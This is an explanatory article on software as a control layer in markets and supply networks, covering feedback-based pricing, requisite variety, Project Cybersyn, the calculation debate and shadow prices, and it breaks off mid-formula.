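# Algorithmic control of economic systems: AI as an added control layer in markets and supply networks

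## Markets and supply networks as feedback systems

Algorithmic control of economic systems is the use of software to set or steer prices, orders and allocations in a market or supply network. The software is usually added to an existing business as a control layer. It monitors the business and changes its prices or orders, while ownership and contracts stay the same. Airlines, hotels, ride-hailing platforms and supermarkets all use software of this kind.

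Suppose someone buys a box of strawberries from a supermarket's website. Days earlier, a forecasting program estimated how many boxes the local store would sell. An ordering program used that estimate to order from a warehouse, which ordered from a grower. Software may also have helped workers inspect the pallet when it arrived. *Are grocers making smart investments in back-end AI?* (Wells, 2026) reports that Albertsons, a US grocery chain, gave its warehouse workers a program for judging whether pallets of strawberries meet its quality standards. Albertsons also has a shopping assistant that turns a vague request into a full online basket. Other programs offer the customer a delivery slot, plan the picker's route through the store and set the price on the website and on the digital shelf label. Each program changes the numbers that the others work from, even if nobody has connected them.

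### Prices and orders as signals

A price carries information about conditions people cannot see. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his account of markets on this point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When a raw material becomes scarce, he writes, the higher price is enough to make tens of thousands of users economise on it, with no order from anyone and "without more than perhaps a handful of people knowing the cause" (reprinted in Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*).

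Orders also carry information, but less clearly. A grower who receives an order for 400 boxes learns something about shoppers, but the order combines what they bought with what the store wants to keep in its stockroom, and the grower cannot tell the two apart.

Both signals are part of feedback loops. A shortage raises the price, the higher price brings out more supply and puts off some buyers, and the shortage shrinks. Engineers call this negative feedback, because a deviation sets off a response that reduces it. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) follows an older reading of Adam Smith's self-regulating market as a negative feedback mechanism. *Feedback Systems*, a textbook by Åström and Murray for scientists and engineers, applies the same tools to social systems as to physical ones.

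A stockroom illustrates the basic terms of feedback control. The store has 40 boxes (the state) and wants 60 (the target), so it is 20 short (the error). It orders more (the response), and delivery takes two days (the delay). The gain is the size of the response relative to the error. Ordering 20 boxes for a shortfall of 20 is a gain of one, and ordering ten is a gain of a half. *The Newtonian Mechanics of Demand* (2023) describes this loop for both prices and stock and proposes running it with a standard industrial controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

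Delivery delays can make an ordering program buy too much. If a store has 40 boxes, a target of 60 and no sales, the program orders 20. If it counts the shelf again the next day, before the truck has come, it finds the same 40 boxes and orders another 20. By the third day the store has 80. Mistakes like this contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as the orders pass from retailers up to factories.

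A firm can also act before any error appears, which engineers call feedforward. Walmart uses AI to work out how to reroute or position stock ahead of severe weather, according to *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026). Feedforward avoids the delay, but it is only as accurate as the forecast, so in practice a firm also needs feedback to correct for the forecast's mistakes.

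### A price-setting program, worked through

Suppose the shops in a town want 100 − 2p crates of strawberries a day when the price is p dollars a crate, and growers bring 3p crates. The two are equal at p = 20, where 60 crates change hands. A program sets the price. Nobody has given it either formula, and all it receives is the day's excess demand, the number of crates wanted minus the number brought. Each day it applies one rule:

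new price = old price + k × excess demand

Here k is the gain. The program does the job that the economist Léon Walras gave to an imaginary market-maker who collects bids. *Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) describes the process as adjusting the price gradually until demand equals supply. Economists still use Walras's word for it, *tâtonnement*, or groping.

Excess demand is (100 − 2p) − 3p, which is 100 − 5p, or −5(p − 20). Write e for the error, p − 20. The rule then becomes

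new e = e − 5k × e = (1 − 5k) × e

so every day multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − 5k. The error dies away if that number lies between −1 and 1, which means k between 0 and 0.4. At k = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.5 and the error halves daily. At k = 0.2 it is zero, and the price lands on 20 in one step. Between 0.2 and 0.4 the multiplier is negative: the price overshoots, comes back too far the other way, and still settles. At exactly 0.4 it bounces for ever between two values. At k = 0.5 each error is one and a half times the last, with the sign reversed.

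Now let the data arrive a day late, so that today's change responds to yesterday's excess demand:

new e = e − 5k × (previous e)

With k = 0.2, the setting that was perfect earlier, the program raises the price from 10, where it also stood the day before, to 20. That is the right price, but the program is still using the shortage recorded at 10, so it raises the price again, to 30. The data on the glut also arrive late, so the price cycles between 10 and 30 indefinitely.

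| Day | k = 0.1 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2, data one day late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 15.00 | 25.00 | 35.00 | 20 |
| 2 | 17.50 | 17.50 | −2.50 | 30 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 21.25 | (no meaning) | 30 |
| 4 | 19.38 | 19.38 | | 20 |
| 5 | 19.69 | 20.31 | | 10 |
| 6 | 19.84 | 19.84 | | 10 |

To find the general limit, we can assume the error is multiplied by some number z each day, which gives z² − z + 5k = 0. When k is above 0.05, the two roots are complex, so the price oscillates, and each root has size √(5k). The oscillation fades only if that size is below 1, so k must stay under 0.2. One day of delay therefore halves the safe range and lowers the point at which overshooting begins from k = 0.2 to k = 0.05.

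The 5 in these formulas is a property of the market, the slope of demand plus the slope of supply. Suppose shops became more sensitive to price, so that they wanted 200 − 7p crates. The market would still clear at 20 dollars and 60 crates, but the slopes would now add up to 10, and with no delay the limit on k would drop from 0.4 to 0.2. A program that had been stable at k = 0.3 would start to diverge, even though its code had not changed.

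Whether the price settles depends on how often it is updated as well as on the gain. If it changed continuously instead of once a day, any positive k would bring it to 20. More generally, *General Equilibrium as a Topological Field Theory* (2012) credits Donald Saari with showing in 1985 that a price process that is stable in continuous time can be unstable in discrete steps. It adds that the instability arises in models where all prices change simultaneously and publicly. Such changes were hard to make in a shop with paper price tags, but software makes them easy.

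Reducing k does not always prevent divergence either. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) studies markets for tasks that people would rather avoid, and finds cases where the simple rule diverges at any step size. A modified rule based on relative demand converges there if its steps shrink over time.

Ethereum, a blockchain network that processes transactions in batches called blocks, sets its base fee much as the program in the strawberry example sets prices. A fixed formula raises the fee when blocks are fuller than a target and lowers it when they are emptier. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) found that the fee stabilises itself under a range of conditions but turns chaotic in extreme ones, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the adjustment parameter, which is the gain. In the simulations of *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*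 (2022), small changes in that parameter dramatically changed the path of fees. The simulated users were willing to pay nearly identical amounts (a mean of 210 with a standard deviation of 2.5), so a slight rise in the fee drives most of them off at once. This makes the demand curve very steep, and steep demand also made k = 0.3 unsafe for the strawberries. Fees should be easier to stabilise when users differ more in what they are willing to pay.

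Supply networks behave similarly, but delays can enter in more places. *Network-Induced Oscillatory Behavior in Material Flow Networks* models firms that supply materials to one another and finds that immediate price adjustment stabilises the network efficiently. With any delay, some network shapes produce oscillations, which can fade, or can grow when firms adapt quickly. A simple chain, in which each firm supplies only the next, lacks the mathematical property that causes these particular oscillations.

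### Three kinds of software

The strawberry program follows a fixed rule, for which a person chose the formula and the value of k. An optimiser is a closely related program that takes a description of the problem and computes the best answer for a stated objective. Given both formulas and the objective of clearing the market, an optimiser immediately returns a price of 20 dollars. If the objective is to maximise revenue from the same shops, it returns 25 dollars, and the shops buy 50 crates instead of 60. Programs of this family have the advantage of often being provably correct and entirely transparent, according to *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026).

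A learning algorithm starts without the formulas. It tries prices, records the profit or sales that follow, and shifts towards the prices that did well. Its gain is learned in training rather than written down, and it can change as new data come in.

An LLM agent is a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, that can take actions such as posting a price or placing an order. Its instructions are in ordinary language ("keep the shelves full, avoid waste"), and it can read a supplier's email as easily as a sales table. It has no k to look up, so finding out how strongly it reacts to a shortage requires showing it shortages and measuring its response.

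Firms combine different kinds of algorithm, and an experiment described by Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggests why. The task was to divide a fixed budget among AI agents working on a shared project. In one version, a language model split the money itself. In the other, the model only estimated how much quality each sum would buy on each task, and conventional optimising code did the split. The second version kept more of the quality that an unlimited budget would have achieved, and its lead grew as budgets shrank and projects got harder. The models were decent at forecasting but weaker at optimising. An agent that can run an optimiser as a tool may avoid much of that weakness, so the result is better evidence about how to build such systems than about the limits of what they can do.

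### How far firms use them now

Any of these programs can recommend a price or an order to a person, or act on its own, and surveys rarely separate the two. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) points out that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any economic decision to them, and that harmonised global data on delegation do not yet exist. The adoption figures below are therefore better read as upper limits on how many of the surveyed firms let the programs decide.

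The Bank of England asked more than 1,600 British firms about their pricing in the three months to January 2026. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports that 21% used market-responsive pricing, in which algorithms adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors. Firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year. In 2025, the consultancy Simon-Kucher surveyed over 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that 41% said they used AI software to gather market intelligence and 28% said they used it for "real-time price optimization".

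Software most clearly acts on its own in markets where prices change too fast for a person to approve each one. Algorithms allocate and price online advertising slots, and ride-hailing platforms match drivers to riders and raise fares in real time. Hotels also change prices much more often than they used to. Lombardelli and Patel estimate that about 80% of UK room rates change at least monthly, up from around 15% in 2005.

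Ordinary shops change prices more slowly. Walmart is putting digital labels in all its US stores, and Morrisons plans them for all 497 of its British supermarkets, according to GB News' *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing'*. The labels remove most of the cost of changing a price, which makes a faster feedback loop possible, but retailers still mostly update prices on a regular schedule, often weekly. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, which sells retail software, told Durbin and D'Innocenzio that changing prices through the day is "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise. Farquhar has a commercial interest in the matter, but researchers who tracked one grocery chain after it installed the labels also found virtually no surge pricing.

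Shops that let software act often use it for markdowns, the price cuts that clear unsold stock. Chain Store Age's *Three cool pricing rollouts from a hot summer* (2026) reports that Bealls, a US discount chain, is automating its markdown decisions using real-time data. Walmart has acknowledged that its markdown system adjusts online prices to predicted demand and shoppers' price sensitivity, according to EMARKETER's *Digital shelf labels promise more connected stores, but pricing concerns remain*.

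The software is widespread in ordering and stock control, and much of it still relies on people to act on its output. Pick n Pay, a South African grocer, is installing a platform in more than 720 stores that forecasts demand and helps staff find gaps on shelves. The company says a pilot cut order-picking times by about 30%, according to ITWeb's *Pick n Pay targets faster online orders with AI* (2026). Dollar General uses Relex's platform to manage ordering schedules, lead times and supplier coordination (Stroh, *Dollar General deploys AI across distribution centers, stores*, 2026).

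Vendors now describe many such products as "agentic". Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, told supply chain planners in May to discount the label, because most of these products only interpret questions, make recommendations and converse. Gartner considers a product autonomous if it generates plans, chooses the best one and carries it out without human intervention. For now, the firm endorses routine uses where mistakes do little harm, such as forecasting for products with steady sales or changing replenishment settings. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025, only 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI. Gartner (2026) nevertheless predicts that by 2031 companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention.

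Only a small share of shoppers will be comfortable giving an AI agent full purchasing power in the near future, according to a study covered in *AI power shoppers will remain scant in 2027* (Silberstein, 2026), but retailers are preparing for such customers.

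## What it means for an algorithm to control an economic system

A supermarket's pricing program changes what shoppers pay for strawberries, but that alone does not give it control of the strawberry market. Engineers use "control" narrowly to mean adjusting a system's input until its output behaves as desired, as a thermostat does with a heater. They can usually take the desired output as given. In a market, people often disagree about the desired output, because a shop, its suppliers and its customers want different prices.

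*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition excludes results that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise, and results that depend on luck, such as winning a lottery.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish the entity, which sets the goal, from the system, which achieves it. The entity may be a person, a firm or a government, and the system may include people, machines and contracts. An ordinary thermostat is only a system, because someone else chose the temperature. Likewise, if a retailer uses a pricing program to maximise profit and profits follow the retailer's plans, the retailer is in control and the program is its means. But they allow an AI to count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

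### Four requirements

To control a system, an entity must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being useful. Goals exist at different levels. To stay profitable, a grocer tries to waste less fruit, so it sets a target of 60 boxes of strawberries per store. If the grocer can change that target but its software supplier decides how to measure waste, the grocer controls the target but has lost some control over the higher-level goal of reducing waste. This is why Chin and colleagues insist on asking who is in control, and at what level.

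The system also needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. Each step can fail independently. If a stolen box still counts as stock, for instance, sensing has failed, and the ordering program will make the wrong decision even if it works correctly. Interventions can be incentives rather than commands. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus for meeting a target but lets them decide how to meet it. Much economic control is indirect in this way. A ride-hailing platform, for example, can raise fares in a district to attract drivers without ordering anyone to go there.

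Requisite variety, the third requirement, means having enough different responses for the disturbances that arise. Only the responses the system will actually use count. A heater powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard can't do so if it is locked at half power, and a pricing program that is allowed to move prices by only 2% a week is limited in a similar way.

Finally, the goals of the parts have to support the goals of the whole. Suppose a retailer judges its pricing program by sales and its ordering program by how little stock it holds. The pricing program may cut the price of strawberries just as the ordering program lets the shelf run empty. This requirement applies only to goals that affect one another.

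These last two requirements can conflict. A company that forbids drivers to leave the planned route keeps them aligned with its schedule, but they cannot detour when a road closes.

### How many responses are enough?

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) presents requisite variety as a theorem about counting.

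Imagine a shop that knows each morning how many crates of strawberries its customers will want that day, somewhere from 1 to 12. Its supplier sells only loads of 4, 8 or 12 crates, and the shop throws away what is left at night. So there are twelve possible disturbances and three possible responses. The best the shop can do is this:

| Crates wanted | Crates ordered | Crates left over |
|---|---|---|
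| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 3, 2, 1 or 0 |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 8 | 3, 2, 1 or 0 |
| 9, 10, 11 or 12 | 12 | 3, 2, 1 or 0 |

That leaves four different outcomes, and no ordering rule can leave fewer. Each size of load produces a given outcome, such as no crates left over, for only one level of demand, so three sizes can produce it for at most three levels. Covering all twelve levels therefore takes at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. Ashby also wrote the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The disturbances have a variety of 3.58 bits and the responses 1.58 bits, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

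The proof assumes that no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Suppose the supplier agrees to take back any odd crate, so that three leftover crates become two and one becomes none. Each load can now turn two levels of demand into the same outcome, and the minimum falls to 12 ÷ (3 × 2) = 2. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticises the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" because passive buffering also absorbs disturbances. In supply networks, spare stock provides much of this buffering, so a firm that cuts its stock needs a wider range of responses to compensate.

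The law gives the minimum variety a controller needs, but meeting that minimum does not guarantee control. It is based on the number of different outcomes, not on how good they are, so the variety a shop needs depends on how much waste it will accept. A shop that accepts up to three wasted crates already has enough variety, but a shop that wants no waste needs twelve sizes of load.

Ashby also applied the law to politics, arguing that a dictator can do only as much regulating as one person can, however absolute the dictator's power seems. Software loosens that limit because a manager can set one objective and a program can turn it into a separate price for every product in every store. The program still needs enough information. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate. For example, a program that receives only total weekly fruit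 sales cannot respond to a shortage of strawberries.

Ashby distinguished regulation from control. The controller chooses a target, and the regulator holds the outcome there. If the regulator is perfect, the controller can get any outcome within range by setting it as the target. This suggests testing for control in practice by changing the target and seeing whether the outcome follows.

### Does a good controller need a model?

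*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a narrower theorem than its title suggests. It is the usual source for the intuitive idea that a program needs an accurate picture of a market to control it.

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem concerns a system whose state varies at random and a regulator that chooses a response. The state and the response together determine the outcome. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, is as low as possible. The theorem states that the simplest regulator to reach this minimum always gives the same response to the same state, so the response R is a function of the state S, written R = h(S).

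To see why, suppose that in one state the regulator tosses a coin to choose between two responses with different outcomes. If it instead always chose the response whose outcome is already more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the coin-tossing regulator was not the best possible. If both responses lead to the same outcome, tossing the coin doesn't affect the result but adds needless complexity. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example in which a randomising regulator produces one outcome five times in six and another the rest of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Without the randomness, the same outcome occurs every time and the entropy is zero.

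This proof does not require the regulator to contain a model in the ordinary sense. Conant and Ashby accepted that some regulators that are not models are equally successful, though more complicated than they need to be. A program that gives the same response to every state also satisfies R = h(S), and in some systems that is the best policy. johnswentworth (2023) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal regulator behaves as though it had first worked out the state of the system, but may not actually do so internally.

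Low entropy is also not what most people mean by success. A thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F achieves very low entropy. One reader commenting on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city regulator that does nothing, which leaves the streets predictably full of garbage.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result by changing what "model" means. Whenever a system can keep things within an acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings. But those beliefs may be trivial, and the observer partly chooses them.

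Chin and colleagues cite the 1970 theorem as showing that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, but Conant and Ashby proved less than that. Having a good model is still sensible practical advice, since the ordering program that ignored boxes on the truck bought too many. But the strawberry program found a price of 20 dollars without a formula for demand or supply. Good results are therefore weak evidence that a pricing program contains an accurate model of its market, or even a recognizable one.

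### Control and its neighbours

Influence is weaker than control. A shopper who buys strawberries affects the price slightly but cannot choose a price and bring it about.

People can coordinate without anyone controlling them. In Hayek's example of a scarce raw material, thousands of users economise when its price rises, although none of them chose the new price. Software that shows growers what shops need helps them coordinate in a similar way. The software becomes a means of control when someone can use it to choose a result, such as a smaller harvest, and reliably get the growers to produce it.

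Automation concerns who or what does the work. A timer that orders 20 boxes every Monday automates ordering, but it cannot measure the stock on the shelf, so it will not keep it at a target level when sales vary. A committee working from paper records can control stock far better than the timer.

Owners have a legal right to their property, but they do not always have the information or the means to get what they want from it. A landlord who accepts every rent a program proposes still owns the building.

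### Recognising an added control layer

An added control layer is software that reads the state of an existing market or supply network and sets or steers its prices, orders or allocations without changing ownership or contracts. Software can meet this definition regardless of who exercises control through it. Identifying who does also requires asking who sets the software's goal, who can change that goal, and whether the people affected can refuse in practice.

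| Case | Who sets the goal? | Who can change it? | Is refusal practical? | Added control layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home thermostat | The occupant | The occupant | Yes, by switching it off | No, because there is no market or supply network underneath |
| Rent recommendation that landlords may refuse | The software company, perhaps with its clients | Mainly the software company | It depends on the cost of refusing | Yes, if rents reliably follow the recommendations |
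| Central bank's interest rate | The government or the bank, under the law | The same bodies | Hardly, for a commercial bank | No, if people choose the rate |
| Automatic reorder system | The retailer | The retailer | Yes, if staff can correct an order | Yes |

The rent recommendation is the hardest to classify, because the same program can be advice to one landlord and a control layer for another. A high acceptance rate doesn't show which it is. If landlords accept 95 recommendations out of 100, they may agree with the program, or they may find refusing too much trouble. It is better to look at what happens when they disagree with the program, or whether rents change when the software company changes its objective.

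A central bank has considerable control over an economy without an added control layer. It pursues a goal, such as low inflation, by gathering data, deciding and intervening. It changes the cost of borrowing for nearly everyone without ordering anyone to borrow less. If the bank's committee handed the decision to a program, the bank would have an added control layer by this definition, even if borrowers noticed no difference.

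The retailer keeps control of the reorder system as long as its staff have a working override, which is the practical ability to stop an algorithm, reverse its decision or change its objective. An "edit order" button is not enough if nobody has time to check the orders.

### Project Cybersyn

Between 1971 and 1973, Chile tried to build a computer-assisted control system for its state industries. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, had nationalized all the major mining firms and 68 other companies by the end of 1971. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, Medina (2006) describes how nationalization gave the government little control over these companies. The governing parties divided the managers' jobs equally among themselves without regard to talent, and some workers refused to listen to managers from rival parties.

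In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to the management of companies. Beer came to Chile that November. The system that he and a mostly Chilean team designed had four parts, according to Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*:

- a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over long distances, to link state firms with Santiago
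- statistical software to study production data and judge whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly or the start of a trend
- an economic simulator in which officials could try out long-term policies
- an operations room where people would see the results and make decisions

The team could use only one mainframe computer, and it built the network from 400 telex machines that a previous government had bought and left in storage. It planned to collect production data from the factories daily. Engineers first had to study every nationalised firm, choose which indicators to monitor and set an acceptable range for each. The software would then show officials which industries most needed attention, replacing long monthly or yearly reports. This was a reasonable response to Ashby's law, because a small staff in Santiago could never match the variety of problems in hundreds of workplaces, so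 the factories had to deal with most of them.

The network's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike intended to halt the economy. The government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, keep track of its trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina concludes that it helped the government survive. It helped by carrying messages, and the people at both ends decided what to do. Even Palladium's admiring *How Capitalist Giants Use Socialist Cybernetic Planning* acknowledges that the operations room was not yet ready.

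Cybersyn never controlled the Chilean economy. It was designed to monitor production in state firms, and it could not control inflation, foreign credit, the price of copper or black-market hoarding. Flores came to believe that even a finished version could not deal with these problems. Beer proposed extending the system to distribution and consumption in December 1972, but a military coup ended the project the following September. According to Medina's book, as quoted in Mueller's *Control*, real-time data processing for most of the economy "remained a pipe dream". Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) dismisses the project as a masterful piece of branding. That is fair to say of the operations room, which became famous although it was never used to run anything, but it ignores the network's practical use during the strike.

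Cybersyn was also not an added control layer in the sense used here, because the state had taken over the firms first, and the software analysed production while people went on deciding prices and orders. Although the government could set goals, Cybersyn failed to control the economy because its data were incomplete, the government had few responses to a foreign credit squeeze, and the striking truck owners wanted to bring the government down.

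### When the controlled have goals of their own

Mueller, a political economist, thinks that projects like Beer's rest on a mistake about what societies are. A company resembles a machine in that it is supposed to have a well-specified objective, but a society consists of people and organisations with different purposes, who should have a part in controlling any system that controls them.

Some social theorists argue that nobody can command a social system from outside, only disturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that these theorists still recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, and that there is no reason not to call this control if it reliably produces the outcome someone wanted. This is a good answer to the claim that control is impossible, but it does not settle who should choose the outcome.

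Beer's answer was to give the people being controlled a place in the system. Allende had insisted from the start on a decentralising design in which workers participated. When Beer, explaining his diagram, came to the top position, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people). After the strike, Beer argued that workers should control how Cybersyn was used and design the models of their own factories, since nobody knew the plants better. He also wanted them to have access to the operations room, and he helped design controls for it that required no typing. A related proposal, Cyberfolk, would have put a dial in every home so that citizens could show how satisfied they were with a policy or a televised speech.

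Mueller objects that nobody had worked out how turning the dial would change a law or bind an official. Beer's plans for the factories had the same weakness. Workers would have supplied much of the knowledge and made many of the decisions, but the government set the aim of raising production, and Cybersyn included no new procedure for workers to replace that aim. They still had to rely on unions, parties and elections to change it.

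A company that adds a control layer avoids part of this difficulty because it can choose one objective for its own software. But the shoppers whose prices the software sets and the drivers whose work it allocates can't choose or change that objective, though they can turn down an offer if they have an alternative.

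## Whether computation can replace prices

Companies already use software to divide stock, truck space and working hours among competing uses, as prices do in a market. Since 1920, economists have argued about whether a whole economy could be run this way without a market. This dispute, known as the socialist calculation debate, was about governments, but it also helps explain what a company's software can do alone and what it depends on markets for.

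### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, accepted that a socialist state could keep money and a market for consumer goods. If people swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials would know how highly people valued each. The difficulty lay with production goods, such as coal, machines and land. The argument has four premises:

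- To choose sensibly between ways of making something, a planner must compare their costs.
- The costs consist of unlike things, such as steel and labour, so comparing them requires a common unit.
- Only exchange between owners produces that unit, which is a money price.
- Under socialism the state owns all production goods, so nobody exchanges them and they have no prices.

Mises concluded that planners would be guessing. They would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but not whether to generate electricity from a river or enlarge a coal mine. He made an exception for state firms inside a market economy, because they can use market prices. A supermarket's software can likewise work out whether a second delivery is worth the cost, because markets have already priced fuel, labour and strawberries.

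Critics attacked the third premise. The economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had described a socialist economy as a set of simultaneous equations, whose solution would include a price for every production good. Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice.

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid solving them. A central planning board would announce prices for production goods. Factory managers would take those prices as given, choose the cheapest methods, and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up. The strawberry program followed the same rule for a single good. Hayek doubted that the managers would cooperate and, according to Jacek Kochanowicz's 1990 introduction to Mises's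 essay, thought the board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' figures.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek turned from solving the equations to getting the data for them. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that is standing idle or a surplus that could cover a shortage. This knowledge is spread across many people and changes daily. Statistics lose much of it because they combine goods that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, who could use prices to learn what mattered about the rest of the economy. But he conceded that even a single mind with all the data would have to attach a number to each scarce resource. Both sides agreed that an economy needs something like prices, but they disagreed about where those could come from.

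In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that if he were rewriting his essay, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?", because an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as an old-fashioned computing device that was slow and might oscillate or never settle. Each wrong price along the way also caused people to gain or lose money, whereas a computer could test prices without affecting anyone's income. Lange still wanted markets for problems too big for any computer, and for consumer goods, where actual sales would have to confirm the forecasts.

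This was a good answer to the 1930s objection but not to Hayek's 1945 argument, because it assumed that somebody already had the equations. Without the formulas for strawberry demand and supply, even a computer would have to test prices on real shops and growers.

### Shadow prices

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to calculate prices for production goods without trading them. He pioneered linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. According to *In the service of plenty*, he imagined applying it beyond individual production units.

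Suppose a kitchen makes jam and sorbet. A batch of either takes one hour. A batch of jam uses one crate of strawberries, and a batch of sorbet uses three. The kitchen has 4 hours and 6 crates. In hundreds of dollars, a batch of jam is worth 3 and a batch of sorbet is worth 4. With x batches of jam and y of sorbet, neither of them negative, the problem is:

maximise 3x + 4y

subject to x + y ≤ 4 (hours) and x + 3y ≤ 6 (crates)

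The best value always occurs at a corner, where limits meet. Apart from making nothing, there are three corners:

| Plan | Hours used | Crates used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 jam, 0 sorbet | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 jam, 2 sorbet | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 jam, 1 sorbet | 4 | 6 | 13 |

The best plan is x = 3, y = 1, worth 13. With a fifth hour, the kitchen could make 4.5 batches of jam and half a batch of sorbet, worth 15.5. The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much one more unit improves the best attainable result, so the shadow price of an hour is 2.5. A seventh crate instead would raise the total to 13.5, so the shadow price of a crate is 0.5.

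The same numbers could serve as market prices. Suppose separate firms make the jam and the sorbet, renting the kitchen for 2.5 an hour and buying strawberries for 0.5 a crate. A batch of jam costs 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and a batch of sorbet costs 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, so both firms break even. A third firm considers making tarts, which need two hours and one crate per batch and sell for 5 a batch. It decides against them because a batch would cost 5.5 to make. A planner would also reject the tarts, because a batch would displace jam and sorbet worth 5.5.

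The prices alone do not lead the jam firm to make three batches, because it breaks even whether it makes one or ten. Three batches of jam and one of sorbet is the only combination of the two that uses exactly 4 hours and 6 crates. If the kitchen charged 2.4 an hour, both firms would profit on every batch and want unlimited hours. A program that set the rent from excess demand would face extremely steep demand, which is what made the strawberry price hard to stabilise. The shadow prices also hold only within a range. An extra hour is worth 2.5 until the kitchen has six hours, after which more time is worth nothing because there are no strawberries left to cook.

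*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies Kantorovich's result to an imagined economy in which machines do all production and management. Each process, such as building engines or assembling cars, turns some goods into others at an adjustable rate. The objective is to maximise consumption, weighted by the prices consumers pay. Engines that go only into cars have no consumer price, so the optimisation supplies a shadow price for them. A plan meets the conditions for an optimum exactly when every process in use breaks even at these prices and no unused process would make a profit. A central planner and profit-seeking agents could therefore settle on the same plan.

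McAllester's theorem can be used to check a plan but doesn't provide a way to find one, and it assumes fixed, linear technology. He expects a real automated economy to adjust production rates step by step, remeasuring consumer prices as it goes, and he leaves open whether that process might drift away from what people want. A plan can also pass the test while missing a product people would buy, because an intermediate good that has never been offered to consumers is given a consumer price of zero. Such an economy still uses market prices, because it measures the value of finished goods through consumers' purchases.

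### When local knowledge can move

Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot depends on that person's knowledge being hard to transfer. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model what happens if AI makes that knowledge easy to transfer.

A hypothetical chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with a local manager. A manager can put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Her effort depends on how much of the resulting profit she can bargain for, which depends on who owns the café. If she owns it, she has something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail.

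The model divides profit by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. Because the two managers cannot form a group without headquarters, a manager's reward for extra effort is a third of what that effort adds when all three work together, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works with headquarters alone, plus half of what it adds when she works on her own.

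Let v be what her effort adds when she works with headquarters and uses only her own café. The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1 and shows how many times larger that gain becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of v that she could achieve by herself, from 0 to 1. The part of her reward from all three working together is the same whoever owns the cafés. The rest is:

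headquarters owns the cafés: (1/6)λv

managers own the cafés: (1/6)v + (1/2)αv

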